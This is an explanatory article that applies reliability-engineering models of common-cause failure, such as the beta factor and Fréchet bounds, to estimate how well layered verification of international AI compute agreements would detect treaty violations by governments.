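# Common-cause failure models for layered verification of AI agreements

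## Verification layers, missed violations and shared causes of failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components through one shared cause. Reliability engineers have modelled such failures since the 1970s, above all in nuclear power plants, where several pumps or generators can do the same job and safety depends on at least one of them working. Proposals for verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) similarly combine several ways of detecting a violation, in the hope that a government that evades one will be caught by another. How much each extra layer adds depends on how often the layers fail together, and the engineers' models are a natural starting point for estimating this.

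### What an agreement might restrict, and who would check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues cite a figure of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, so a new run of that size would break the agreement. Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the chips are, so the draft also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices)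 outside monitored facilities. When they published the proposal, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, list other possible rules: regular tests of the most capable models for dangerous abilities, a halt to deployment while a model poses unmanageable risks, public disclosure of training compute, shared access to leading models, and limits on military specialisation. They argue that most of the checking is the same whichever rule the parties choose. Verifiers have to establish which models, data and code a country actually ran on its large computing clusters, and can then run the tests the rule requires.

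The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the prover is the party being checked. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. A prover could be a company, but under a treaty it would more likely be a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be the rival government or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance on behalf of many states.

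In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the prover declares at regular intervals what large clusters it owns and what it has used them for. The verifier checks that the declarations are accurate, that the declared activity complies with the rules, and that nothing is missing. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for months. Baker and colleagues assume the prover is a highly motivated major government. This matters because such a government can look for a single trick that defeats several checks together.

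### Six layers

A verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could, if fully built, check compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which would detect violations in a different way.

1. On-chip security features: the prover's AI chips keep cryptographically signed records of what they ran, and a forbidden training run leaves a record that contradicts the declaration.
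2. Network taps: devices between the chips copy a random sample of the data passing through, and the verifier finds traffic that the declared work cannot explain.
3. Analog sensors: meters show the chips drawing more power than the declared work needs, or the verifier re-runs part of that work on trusted chips and cannot reproduce the claimed result.
4. Whistleblower programmes: an employee who knows of the violation reports it through a protected channel, perhaps for a reward.
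5. Interviews: employees under questioning contradict one another or let something slip.
6. National intelligence activities: another state's agents, intercepts or hackers obtain evidence without the prover's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues call these six approaches "largely independent" in both the abstract and the summary, but they do not quantify "largely" in the main text. They also say that the layers would give "substantial redundancy" and that each would offer separate, meaningful evidence of compliance.

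An appendix on method explains how the six layers were chosen. Candidate mechanisms were collected from the literature, interviews and other fields. Those that looked plausibly robust were then divided into sets that overlapped as little as possible, with similar assumptions and trade-offs inside each set. This is a sensible procedure, and it partly supports the claim that the layers are independent. If two mechanisms rest on the same assumption and both go into one layer, the failure of that assumption disables only that layer.

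Layers that share no mechanisms can still fail at the same time. Baker and colleagues describe a case in which three would. If extremely decentralised training became effective, a violator could use a network of thousands of consumer devices instead of data-centre chips. This would undermine the on-chip layer and both off-chip layers, because all three monitor AI chips. The personnel layers might still work, because such a dispersed operation would probably need many accomplices.

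The personnel layers share a weakness because they all depend on a large group of people being unable to keep a secret. The groups have been large. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A prover that confined the violation to a small, well-vetted and closely watched team would leave fewer people who could blow the whistle, be interviewed or be recruited by a foreign service. Automating AI research would also shrink the group, even if the prover had no plan to deceive. The sixth layer would be weakened less than the fourth and fifth because intelligence agencies have methods that don't rely on employees, such as intercepting signals.

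Some links between layers help the verifier. To subvert the on-chip layer, a state might need people to find or design a hardware flaw, tamper with chips, or swap a compromised design into a chipmaking machine, and Baker and colleagues note that each of these people could disclose it. The failure of one layer then makes the failure of another less likely. An analyst who assumes independence could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of detecting a violation, depending on how it is carried out. For a treaty, the cautious assumption that layers fail together is still the one that matters, because the prover chooses how to cheat and has a strong incentive to pick a method with few witnesses.

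It is mostly unknown how well any of the layers would work. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. The personnel layers could start much sooner, but the working paper rates their effectiveness as unclear. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a wider list of mechanisms and similarly conclude that the vast majority are not ready and need years of research first. But they think physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often replace missing technology.

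The evidence for the six layers is analysis on paper. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, and for each mechanism they looked for ways around it, sketched a defence, and looked again. They could outline a plausible defence against every tactic they identified. The working paper had not gone through formal peer review when they released it. This kind of search is good at finding weaknesses in a single mechanism. It is less suited to finding weaknesses that span several, because the analyst examines the mechanisms one at a time and can list only the flaws that someone has thought of.

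### Detection, misses and the product rule

A layer's detection probability is the chance that it reveals a given violation, and its miss probability, p, is one minus that chance. A layer that catches a certain kind of hidden training run nine times in ten has a miss probability of 0.1 for that kind of run. A joint miss occurs when every layer covering a violation fails to reveal it.

Take three of the layers: chip attestation (the signed records of the on-chip layer), a network tap, and power sensors. Assume that each has a miss probability of 0.1. The figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and no measurement stands behind it. If the three layers are independent, their miss probabilities multiply:

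0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three layers each miss one violation in ten, and their misses are independent, the product rule implies that together they would miss one in a thousand. Six such layers would miss one in a million. Stacking layers is appealing because it seems to make verification much more reliable without improving any single layer.

Independence means that one layer's miss does not change the chance that another misses. Without that condition the correct formula is longer. Write A, T and S for the events that attestation, the tap and the sensors miss. Then

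P(A and T and S) = P(A) × P(T given A) × P(S given A and T)

The first factor is still 0.1. The second is the chance that the tap misses a violation that attestation has already missed. Such violations are not typical, since the prover may be unusually skilled or may have found a flaw that the tap shares. Suppose the tap misses 30% of these violations and the sensors miss half of what gets past both. The joint miss probability is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, fifteen times the earlier figure, and detection drops to 98.5%. Each layer could still have an overall miss probability of exactly 0.1, so testing the three layers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

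The phrase "a given violation" in the definition also matters, because some violations are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all violations are easy to see, with a miss probability of 0.01 in each layer, and half are hard, with a miss probability of 0.19. The average in each layer is again 0.1. Suppose too that the layers are independent for any one violation. Cubing the two figures and averaging gives a joint miss probability of about 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 that the product rule predicts from the averages. The joint probability is higher because the same violations are hard for every layer, even though no component has broken and the layers need not share any part.

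Baker and colleagues observe that a small deployment could hide within the error margins of analog sensors and would need few staff, which weakens both the sensor and personnel layers. On-chip records and network taps might still catch it. Averaging the miss probability over large and small violations would conceal the weakness that the sensor and personnel layers share when a violation is small.

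The 99.9% figure also assumes that a single alarm counts as detection. A real verifier may not want to accuse a major power because of one power meter. If each of three independent layers raised a false alarm in 5% of reporting periods, a fully compliant prover would face at least one alarm in about one period out of seven. Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder of responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification through focused investigation to temporary pauses of computing clusters. A verifier that follows up every alarm this way keeps most of the benefit of having several layers. But if it waits for two layers to agree, and each layer independently has a 0.1 chance of missing a violation, the chance of detection is 97.2%, so it fails to act on 28 violations in a thousand instead of one.

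### Root causes and coupling factors

Reactor analysts separate the root cause of a common-cause failure, which is why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which is why the same cause affected several components. Coupling factors include a shared design, supplier, site or staff.

A plant might have three identical emergency pumps and one written maintenance procedure that names the wrong grade of oil. The wrong oil is the root cause, and it is enough to ruin a pump. The coupling factor is the shared procedure, which leads the maintenance crew to ruin all three pumps, perhaps within the same week. An engineer could remove the root cause by correcting the procedure. Alternatively, the plant could use a different procedure for each pump, so that the error would ruin only one.

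A network tap and a power sensor in a data centre might run the same firmware, the low-level software built into a device. A fault in that firmware could make both devices drop some of their readings under heavy load. During a large undeclared training run, the tap would then fail to record the extra traffic and the sensor would fail to record the extra power, so both would report normal activity. The fault is the root cause and the shared firmware is the coupling factor. The two devices fail together even though they measure different physical quantities and belong to separate layers on the list of six.

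Verification layers may come to share components because vetting is slow and expensive. Each government will want to examine the monitoring devices for hidden functions before it allows them near its most sensitive computers, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides have vetted. The obvious way to save time and money is to vet one body of code, one secure enclosure and one supplier, and use them everywhere. Baker and colleagues note that many mechanisms face shared security challenges and that shared solutions may be available. A shared solution is a coupling factor, though it can still be worth having if it makes each device much more reliable than the verifier could otherwise afford. Baker and colleagues also mention running the verifier's computations on devices from different suppliers, which reduces the coupling because a backdoor in one device would show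 up as a disagreement.

A common-cause group is a set of components that analysts judge could fail from the same cause. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the members as usually similar, for example in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The tap and the sensor measure different things, but they could share a manufacturer, a maintenance team and a server hall. By the same test, whistleblower programmes and a power sensor have very little in common, so a treaty designer would gain more independence by pairing these two kinds of layer than by adding another device to the rack.

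### Why reactor analysts stopped multiplying

Suppose that each of the three pumps fails to start once in a thousand demands. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. Suppose also that a shared cause, such as the bad procedure, disables all three once in a hundred thousand demands. That is a hundred times rarer than the failure of a single pump, and the plant's records may contain no example of it. Yet it is ten thousand times more likely than three separate failures coinciding, so it accounts for nearly all of the risk of losing all three pumps. Adding a fourth pump of the same make under the same procedure would make the probability calculated by multiplication a thousand times smaller, but would barely change the actual probability that all the pumps fail.

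Analysts therefore add shared causes to the calculation as separate events. *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a conference paper in the US Department of Energy's archive, reports that risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants have recognised common-cause failures as significant contributors to risk since the 1980s. The paper also lists problems that remain open in estimating the parameters and in handling several common-cause groups, and the NRC guidance warns that modelling uncertainties can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. As a result, a plant operator may spend money on a negligible danger, or a government may reject a workable treaty because someone has assumed that all its verification layers would fail together.

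To make the same correction for AI verification, an analyst needs a number for how strongly the layers depend on one another. Baker and colleagues do not give one in their main text. In a footnote, they consider a prover who spreads a violation over several small breaches. They say the chance of detection would depend on the separate detection probabilities "and their correlation", but do not say how large that correlation is. In the simplest reactor models, the missing number is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable the whole group.

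## The beta factor and the ceiling it puts on detection

The beta factor comes from the General Atomic Company, where Karl Fleming was working on reactor safety. His paper *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) uses the older name for common-cause failures. *Common-Cause Failure Considerations in Predicting HTGR Cooling System Reliability* (Fleming and Hannaman, 1976) describes the company's project to estimate how likely the cooling systems of its gas-cooled reactor were to fail. The NRC's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, which Fleming co-wrote, calls the beta factor the first model that analysts applied to common-cause events in practical risk studies.

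The beta-factor model is still in use. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (2023), found 20 versions, including the original. They call it the de facto standard because IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, includes it. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) also lists it, along with two more elaborate models.

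### Splitting a layer's misses in two

The model needs only two numbers: a layer's miss probability p, and β, the share of p that is due to causes which disable the whole group. Together they split each layer's misses into two parts:

shared part = βp

separate part = (1 − β)p

The parts add up to p, so changing β does not change how well a layer performs on its own. In the running example of chip attestation, a network tap and power sensors, each layer has a miss probability of 0.1. If β is 0.1, the shared part is 0.01 and the independent part is 0.09. Of every ten violations that the tap misses, nine are missed for reasons specific to the tap, such as an unlucky sample of the traffic. The tenth is missed for a reason that causes attestation and the sensors to miss the violation too, perhaps a flaw in software that all three use to sign their records.

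There are then two ways for all m layers to miss a violation. The shared cause can occur, with probability βp. This term appears only once, however many layers there are, because a single occurrence disables them all. Alternatively, each layer can miss for a separate reason. The model treats these reasons as independent, so their probabilities multiply to [(1 − β)p]^m. Adding the two gives

joint miss ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^m

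The formula is approximate because it ignores the chance that a shared cause and a set of separate failures coincide. The error hardly matters here. For three layers at β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.01073, and a calculation that allows for the overlap gives 0.01074.

Fleming's original equations used failure rates, in failures per hour of operation. Modeling a verification layer requires a probability instead, because the layer either reveals a given violation or misses it. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, agreed with an earlier critic, Apostolakis, that a model built on rates could not describe equipment that fails when called on. The NRC manual later expressed the same split in probabilities, and the formula above follows that version.

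### Why more layers stop helping

Adding layers shrinks the separate term very quickly but does not change the shared term, which does not depend on m. The joint miss probability therefore cannot fall below βp, so the detection probability cannot rise above 1 − βp.

With β and p both at 0.1, the ceiling on detection is 99%. One layer misses 10% of violations, two miss 1.81%, three miss 1.07% and four miss 1.007%. Three layers already detect 98.9%, so adding any number of further layers would raise detection by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the layers were independent, the fourth would cut misses by a factor of ten.

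The table gives the joint miss for the running example at four values of β.

| β | Shared term | Separate term | Joint miss, three layers | Ceiling on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.0010 | none below 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0.00097 | 0.0020 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.00500 | 0.00086 | 0.0059 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01000 | 0.00073 | 0.0107 | 99.0% |

The step from 0 to 0.01 is probably the most surprising, because the joint miss probability doubles when only one miss in a hundred has a shared cause. The shared term is larger than the separate term once β exceeds roughly p^(m−1), which is 0.01 for three layers with a miss probability of 0.1. The lower the multiplied figure, the less dependence it takes to make it wrong. For six such layers the threshold is 0.00001, and no realistic testing programme could show that β is below that.

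Reliability courses teach the same point with more extreme numbers. Zio (2025) asks how many parallel components, each with a failure probability of 0.2, would bring a system's failure probability below 10^-10. The answer is fifteen if they fail independently. But the fifteen components share a power supply that fails with probability 10^-5, so the true risk is about 300,000 times the calculated one. Here the analyst can see the power supply on the diagram and model it explicitly. The beta factor is mainly for shared causes missing from the diagram, and its value has to account for all of them.

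For reactor components, β has usually been larger than the smaller values in the table. Samanta and Mitra report that Fleming and Raabe estimated it for six types of component and got values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. At β = 0.2, the three layers would miss 2.05% of violations, and the ceiling would be 98%. Fleming and Raabe thought the similarity across such different equipment meant β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of common-cause failures, but Apostolakis called this inference unacceptable.

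There is little reason to expect the range to carry over to AI verification. A power sensor and a chip's signed log have less in common than two pumps of the same make, which suggests a lower β. But unlike the pumps, the sensor and the log face an opponent who is looking for a flaw they share, which could raise β. There is no record of failures to count, so a value for β would have to come from something like a scored checklist of shared features.

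Even with a good failure record, the estimate of β depends on how operators tested the components. The NRC manual gives an example with two components, 18 single failures and one double failure. If the operators always tested both components together, β is 2/20, or 0.1. If they tested the components on alternating dates, and checked the second one early only when the first had failed, β is 1/19, or about 0.05. Analysts often do not know which schedule a plant followed. In the running example, the joint miss would be about 0.0107 under the first schedule and about 0.0059 under the second.

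### Where effort pays

Suppose the parties to an agreement have the three layers, believe β is 0.1, and can make only one improvement. They could double the number of layers, halve β, or halve the miss probability of every layer.

| Improvement | Joint miss | Reduction in joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0107 | |
| Six layers instead of three | 0.0100 | 7% |
| β halved to 0.05 | 0.0059 | 45% |
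| Every layer's miss probability halved to 0.05 | 0.0051 | 53% |

Doubling the layers is probably the most expensive option, and it barely improves detection. Halving either p or β halves the shared term, which raises the ceiling to 99.5%. Halving p detects slightly more because it also divides the separate term by eight. Halving β while p stays fixed makes the separate term a little larger, because some misses move into it from the shared term.

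That difference disappears when there are many layers. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes that applies the model to data centres, gives an example with ten components that each fail with probability 0.01. With no shared cause, all ten fail together with probability 10^-20. A β of 0.01 raises this to 10^-4. Cutting either β or the component failure probability tenfold then lowers it to 10^-5.

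The result for halving p assumes that β stays at 0.1, so that better layers have fewer shared failures as well as fewer separate ones. Many improvements would not work like that. If engineers gave the tap a better sampling method, the sensors finer resolution and the chips more detailed logs, they might halve each layer's miss probability without fixing the flawed signing software. The shared part would remain 0.01 and the separate part would fall from 0.09 to 0.04. The joint miss probability would then be 0.01006, slightly worse than the result of doubling the layers. β would rise to 0.2, even though the layers would be no more alike than before.

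This problem bears on an old objection to the model. Samanta and Mitra report that Edwards and Watson argued that nobody had shown dependent and independent failures to be similar, so there was little justification for expressing dependent failures as a fraction of the total. The objection seems right to the extent that β is not a fixed property of a design. An analyst can still use the formula safely by tracking the product βp, the actual probability of a cause that makes every layer fail. An improvement that leaves βp unchanged cannot raise the ceiling, even if each layer does much better in its own tests.

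When an improvement reduces the shared part of the miss probability, a few good layers can beat a larger number of mediocre ones. Two layers with miss probabilities of about 0.032 and three layers with miss probabilities of 0.1 both give a joint miss probability of 0.001 if the layers fail independently. At β = 0.1, the joint miss probability is 0.0040 for the two layers and 0.0107 for the three.

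Samanta and Mitra reached a similar conclusion using a different model, designed for cases where a technician repeats one mistake on several units in turn. They compared two units that each fail once in a thousand times with three that each fail once in a hundred. Both arrangements have a one-in-a-million chance of total failure if the mistakes are independent. The two better units had the lower chance of total failure once dependence passed about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Samanta and Mitra thought real values were usually higher, and concluded that it is often better to reduce individual failures than to add units or try to break the dependence between them.

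Extra layers are still useful if the verifier acts only when at least two layers raise an alarm. The comparison so far counts a single alarm as detection. With β = 0.1, a verifier that requires two alarms would fail to act on about 3.3% of violations with three layers and 1.0% with six, a reduction of more than two thirds.

Extra layers can also reduce false accusations. If false alarms are independent and occur at the 5% rate assumed earlier, six layers under a two-alarm rule would falsely accuse a compliant prover in one reporting period out of thirty, compared with one in seven for three layers under a single-alarm rule. The six-layer system would also miss slightly fewer real violations. Once the shared term dominates, the best reason to add another layer may be that it lets the verifier require a second alarm before making an accusation.

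### The same dependence as a correlation

Outside reliability engineering, people more often describe dependence with the correlation coefficient, ρ. For two yes-or-no events it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. When two layers have the same miss probability p, the chance that both miss is

joint miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

To convert β into ρ, set this equal to the beta factor's figure for two layers. With β and p both at 0.1:

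1. The beta factor gives a joint miss of 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181.
2. Independence would give p² = 0.01, so dependence adds 0.0081.
3. Dividing 0.0081 by p(1 − p), which is 0.09, gives ρ = 0.09.

The general formula for the correlation is ρ = β(1 − 2p + βp)/(1 − p). When p is small, ρ is close to β. At p = 0.01, a β of 0.1 gives ρ = 0.099.

A weak correlation can greatly change the probability of a rare event such as a joint miss. At a correlation of 0.09, knowing whether one layer missed would explain less than 1% of the variance in whether the other did, yet if attestation has missed a violation, the chance that the tap misses it too rises from 10% to 18%. With the third layer included, the probability that all three miss is nearly eleven times the product of their individual miss rates. An evaluator who tested two layers on a thousand staged violations would expect 10 double misses under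 independence and 18 under this correlation, a difference that a smaller trial could easily fail to show.

The correlation between pairs of layers does not determine how often three layers fail together. Samanta and Mitra's formula for two units is the one above with their dependence factor k in place of ρ. If k is 0.09 and each unit's basic failure probability is 0.1, the first two units fail together with probability 0.0181, exactly as in the beta factor model. But their formula for three units gives 0.0046, less than half of the beta factor model's 0.0107. The beta factor model gives a higher figure because it attributes much of the probability of a double failure to a shared cause that disables all three units. Once two layers have missed, it gives the third a 59% chance of missing, compared with 25% in Samanta and Mitra's model.

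Even in their milder model, redundancy helps only to a limited extent. For units that each fail one time in a hundred, they found that most of the gain from adding units was gone once k reached about 0.3. Beyond that point, a fourth unit was almost useless.

### What the model assumes, and which way it errs

The beta factor model overestimates the probability of a joint miss because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component. The NRC manual notes that common-cause events in nuclear plants have not always disabled the whole group. It still judges the model reasonably accurate in some cases, and only slightly pessimistic, for groups of up to three or four components, but generally too pessimistic for larger groups. Govardhan Rao and colleagues also conclude that the model works well for pairs but predicts lower reliability than operators observe in more redundant systems. Three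 verification layers are within the range that the manual considers acceptable, but the full set of six that Baker and colleagues propose is outside it. The alpha factor and multiple Greek letter models reduce this pessimism by allowing a cause to disable only part of a group.

Samanta and Mitra explain why a failure may not affect the whole group. A technician who services three pumps in order and makes a mistake on the first may repeat it on the other two. If the technician first makes the mistake on the second pump, the first pump is unaffected, because there is no reason to go back to it. The developers of the beta factor had claimed that their approach treats human error accurately, since a mistake would most likely affect all identical equipment. That claim holds better for a mistake in the written procedure than for one that begins partway through the job. The same distinction would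 apply to inspectors who calibrate verification devices site by site.

The model also assumes that the components are identical, with the same p and the same β. Using the average miss probability for unequal layers also makes the joint miss probability too high. Suppose three independent layers have miss probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.2. Their average is 0.1, which would give a joint miss probability of 0.001, but the true product is 0.00032. The average also makes the shared term too high. At β = 0.1, that term is 0.01, half the best layer's total miss probability. If the analyst instead tests only the best layer and assumes that the rest are as good, the estimate can be too low.

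Borrowing β from other equipment can also bias the result in either direction. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, lists the weaknesses of models that rely on such a ratio, including the beta factor model. These models assume that the ratio transfers from the systems that supplied the data to the system under study, and that every cause of failure can spread. They also omit features of a particular design that spread or contain failures. If treaty designers bought the tap and the sensors from separate suppliers and gave them separate maintenance teams, a borrowed β would not reflect that separation, and the estimated joint miss would be too high. If they ran every device on the same vetted firmware, the borrowed β could be too low.

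The more dangerous assumption is that misses without a shared cause are independent. In the earlier example of easy and hard violations, the layers share no components, yet their misses are not independent. An analyst who looked only for shared components would set β to zero and report a joint miss probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0034. The formula would need a β of about 0.025 to give 0.0034, and that value would fit only that mixture of violations. A prover who always chose the hard kind, which each layer misses 19% of the time, would escape all three layers 0.69% of the time.

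## How much the combined figure moves with dependence

The beta factor model treats all layers as equally likely to miss a violation, but the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose almost certainly would not be. A network tap inside a cluster should catch more than an interviewer trying to notice that somebody is lying. The figures below are illustrative miss probabilities for one kind of violation, a large undeclared training run in a declared data centre. Nobody has measured any of them.

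| Layer | Assumed miss probability |
|---|---|
| On-chip security features | 0.2 |
| Network tap | 0.1 |
| Analog sensors | 0.2 |
| Whistleblower programmes | 0.6 |
| Interviews | 0.7 |
| National intelligence | 0.5 |

If the layers are independent, the joint miss probability is the product of the six figures, 0.00084. The technical layers alone would have a joint miss probability of 0.004. The three personnel layers look valuable in this calculation because they cut that probability nearly fivefold, even though each misses at least half of all violations.

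### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

An analyst who knows nothing about how the layers depend on one another can still say something about the joint miss. A violation that gets past all six layers has, among other things, got past the tap. Joint misses therefore cannot be more common than the tap's misses, and the same holds for every other layer, so the best layer sets the limit:

joint miss ≤ the smallest of the individual miss probabilities

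Here that is 0.1, about 120 times the independent figure. In the worst case, the other five layers add nothing to the tap.

There is also a lower limit. The layers do best when each detects violations that the others miss, so that as little detection as possible goes to waste on the same cases. The six detection probabilities add up to 3.7. Since this is more than 1, the layers could between them cover every violation, and the joint miss could be zero. For n layers the general formula is

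joint miss ≥ the larger of 0 and (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) − (n − 1)

These two limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician who published them in 1935. Ferson and Sentz (2017) note that George Boole had already seen in the nineteenth century what follows from assuming nothing about dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) point out in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that nobody can tighten the bounds without more information, because each bound is the exact value under some pattern of dependence.

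The combined figure in the six-layer example would reach 0.1 only if the other five layers also missed every violation that the tap misses. This would require little dependence for the interviews, since they miss 70% of violations anyway. For the on-chip features and the sensors, half of their misses would have to coincide with the tap's.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme case. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if independent, and one time in ten if perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. The bounds support this. Suppose the existing layers are so dependent that they jointly miss 10% of violations. Adding a whistleblower programme that misses 60%, independently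 of them, would lower the figure to 6%. Adding a second tap that misses 10% and has the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 10%.

Partial knowledge of dependence narrows the range. If the layers are not negatively dependent, meaning that a miss by some of them never makes a miss by another less likely, the probability of a joint miss lies between 0.00084 and 0.1. There is reason to doubt this assumption for some violations, because tampering with chips requires accomplices, who could talk. An analyst might also assume that the three technical layers, as a group, fail independently of the three personnel layers, while knowing nothing about dependence within either group. The probability of a miss is at most 0.1 for the technical group and 0.5 for the personnel group, so the upper limit halves to 0.05.

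The range is sometimes narrower. Ferson and colleagues calculate the risk that a pressure tank ruptures while its pump is running. Assuming independence gives a probability of 3.5 × 10^-5, and dropping every assumption about dependence gives a range from 3 × 10^-5 to 1.4 × 10^-4. The upper end is only four times the independent figure because the failure of the tank or of one particular relay is enough to cause a rupture, and only one step in the calculation requires two failures together. A joint miss requires six failures together, and assuming independence affects the result most in cases like that.

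### β and correlation for unequal layers

When the layers have different miss probabilities, it is no longer obvious which p to multiply by β. Using the average, 0.383, fails at β = 0.3 because the shared part would be 0.115, which exceeds the tap's total miss probability of 0.1. Applying β to each layer separately also fails, because a cause that disables all six layers is a single event with a single probability. At β = 0.1, this method would make the shared part 0.01 for the tap and 0.07 for the interviews.

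The shared cause can't be more probable than a miss by the best layer, so it is natural to define β as a fraction of that layer's miss probability. With β = 0.1, the shared cause has a probability of 0.01. It accounts for a tenth of the tap's misses, a twentieth of the sensors' and about 1.4% of the interviews'. The joint miss probability is 0.011, thirteen times the independent figure. The ceiling on detection described earlier, 1 − βp, still applies, where p is the tap's miss probability.

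Correlation coefficients raise the same difficulty. Even a modest-looking correlation of 0.3 between the tap and the interviews would give a joint miss of 0.111, again more than the tap misses in total. The correlation between two layers this unequal cannot exceed about 0.22. At the other extreme, Ferson and colleagues describe an analyst who enters a correlation of −1 for two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 and gets a joint probability of −0.124.

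### A prover needs only one way through

All of this concerns a single kind of violation, and a prover has several to choose from. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. The verifier has to establish that

- the prover really did what it declared;
- the declared activity complies with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no large undeclared work;
- there are no large undeclared clusters.

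A full layer has one mechanism for each subgoal. The layers back one another up within a subgoal, since any of them might reveal the violation, but strong checks on one subgoal don't make up for weak checks on another. If a government trains a forbidden model in a secret facility, even thorough checks of its declared facilities won't reveal it. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational prover will cheat where it is least likely to be caught.

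The last two subgoals rely on different technical layers. For undeclared work in a declared data centre, the six assumed figures give a joint miss of 0.00084. Taps and power meters cannot watch a data centre that the verifier has never found, so for hidden data centres the technical layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme would be chips that refuse to run unapproved work, tracing chips from the factory to their destruction, and tamper-proof servers with a similar lock. If these miss a hidden data centre with assumed probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the personnel layers do as well as before, and all six layers are independent, the joint miss is 0.021.

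A prover that knows these figures will build the hidden data centre, and the regime will miss 2.1% of violations instead of 0.084%. Even perfect monitoring of the declared data centres would not lower the 2.1% miss rate.

Identifying the weakest subgoal also requires knowing how dependent the checks are. With no negative dependence, the joint miss probability is between 0.00084 and 0.1 for the declared data centre and between 0.021 and 0.4 for the hidden one, so the ranges overlap. If one flaw disabled all the monitoring in declared data centres while the checks for hidden ones were independent, the declared data centre would be the better place to cheat. Baker and colleagues also allow that a prover might accept a higher risk of detection if the safer route were very expensive, as a secret data centre could well be.

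They also caution that the weakest-link argument ignores small violations at several subgoals that add up to a large one. A prover could do half of a forbidden training run on unaccounted-for chips in declared data centres and the other half in a hidden data centre. Each half is easier to miss than the full run, but the prover has to avoid detection in both places.

Suppose the half-sized violations escape detection with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1. If the two escapes are independent, both succeed with probability 0.005, which is worse for the prover than the 0.021 it would get from putting everything in the hidden data centre. If they are as dependent as possible, both succeed with probability 0.05, so splitting the violation more than doubles the prover's chances. The prover breaks even at a correlation of about 0.25. The escapes could be that correlated if, for example, both depended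 on the same few employees keeping quiet.

Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer in which the verifier would set the size limit for each part of the problem at half the limit for the whole. Their framework divides the problem twice, giving four subgoals, so each would have a quarter of the overall limit. This closes the gap in theory, but it requires the verifier to detect violations a quarter of the size, where sensors with wide error margins perform worst.

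### One alarm or two

Dependence matters less when the verifier waits for two layers to agree instead of acting on a single alarm. The table uses the running example of three layers, each with a miss probability of 0.1 and false alarms in 5% of reporting periods. It applies the same β to misses and false alarms.

| β | Missed violations, one alarm suffices | Missed violations, two of three must agree | False accusations, one alarm suffices | False accusations, two of three must agree |
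|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Raising β from 0 to 0.1 multiplies missed violations roughly tenfold under the one-alarm rule, but increases them by less than a fifth under the two-alarm rule. A β of 0.01 is enough to double them under the one-alarm rule, whereas doubling them under the two-alarm rule would take a β close to 0.5. The two-alarm rule is less sensitive to dependence mostly because its miss rate is already much higher at β = 0, since it fails whenever any two layers miss for separate reasons. It still misses more violations than the one-alarm rule at every β below 1.

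A two-alarm rule can do worse than the table suggests, because the only shared causes in the beta-factor model are ones that disable all three layers. Suppose instead that every miss came from a cause that disabled exactly two layers, with a probability of 0.05 for each of the three possible pairs. Each layer would still miss 10% of violations, since it belongs to two pairs. But the verifier would fail to act on 15%, more than with one layer alone. Under a one-alarm rule it would miss none, because the third layer would always raise an alarm.

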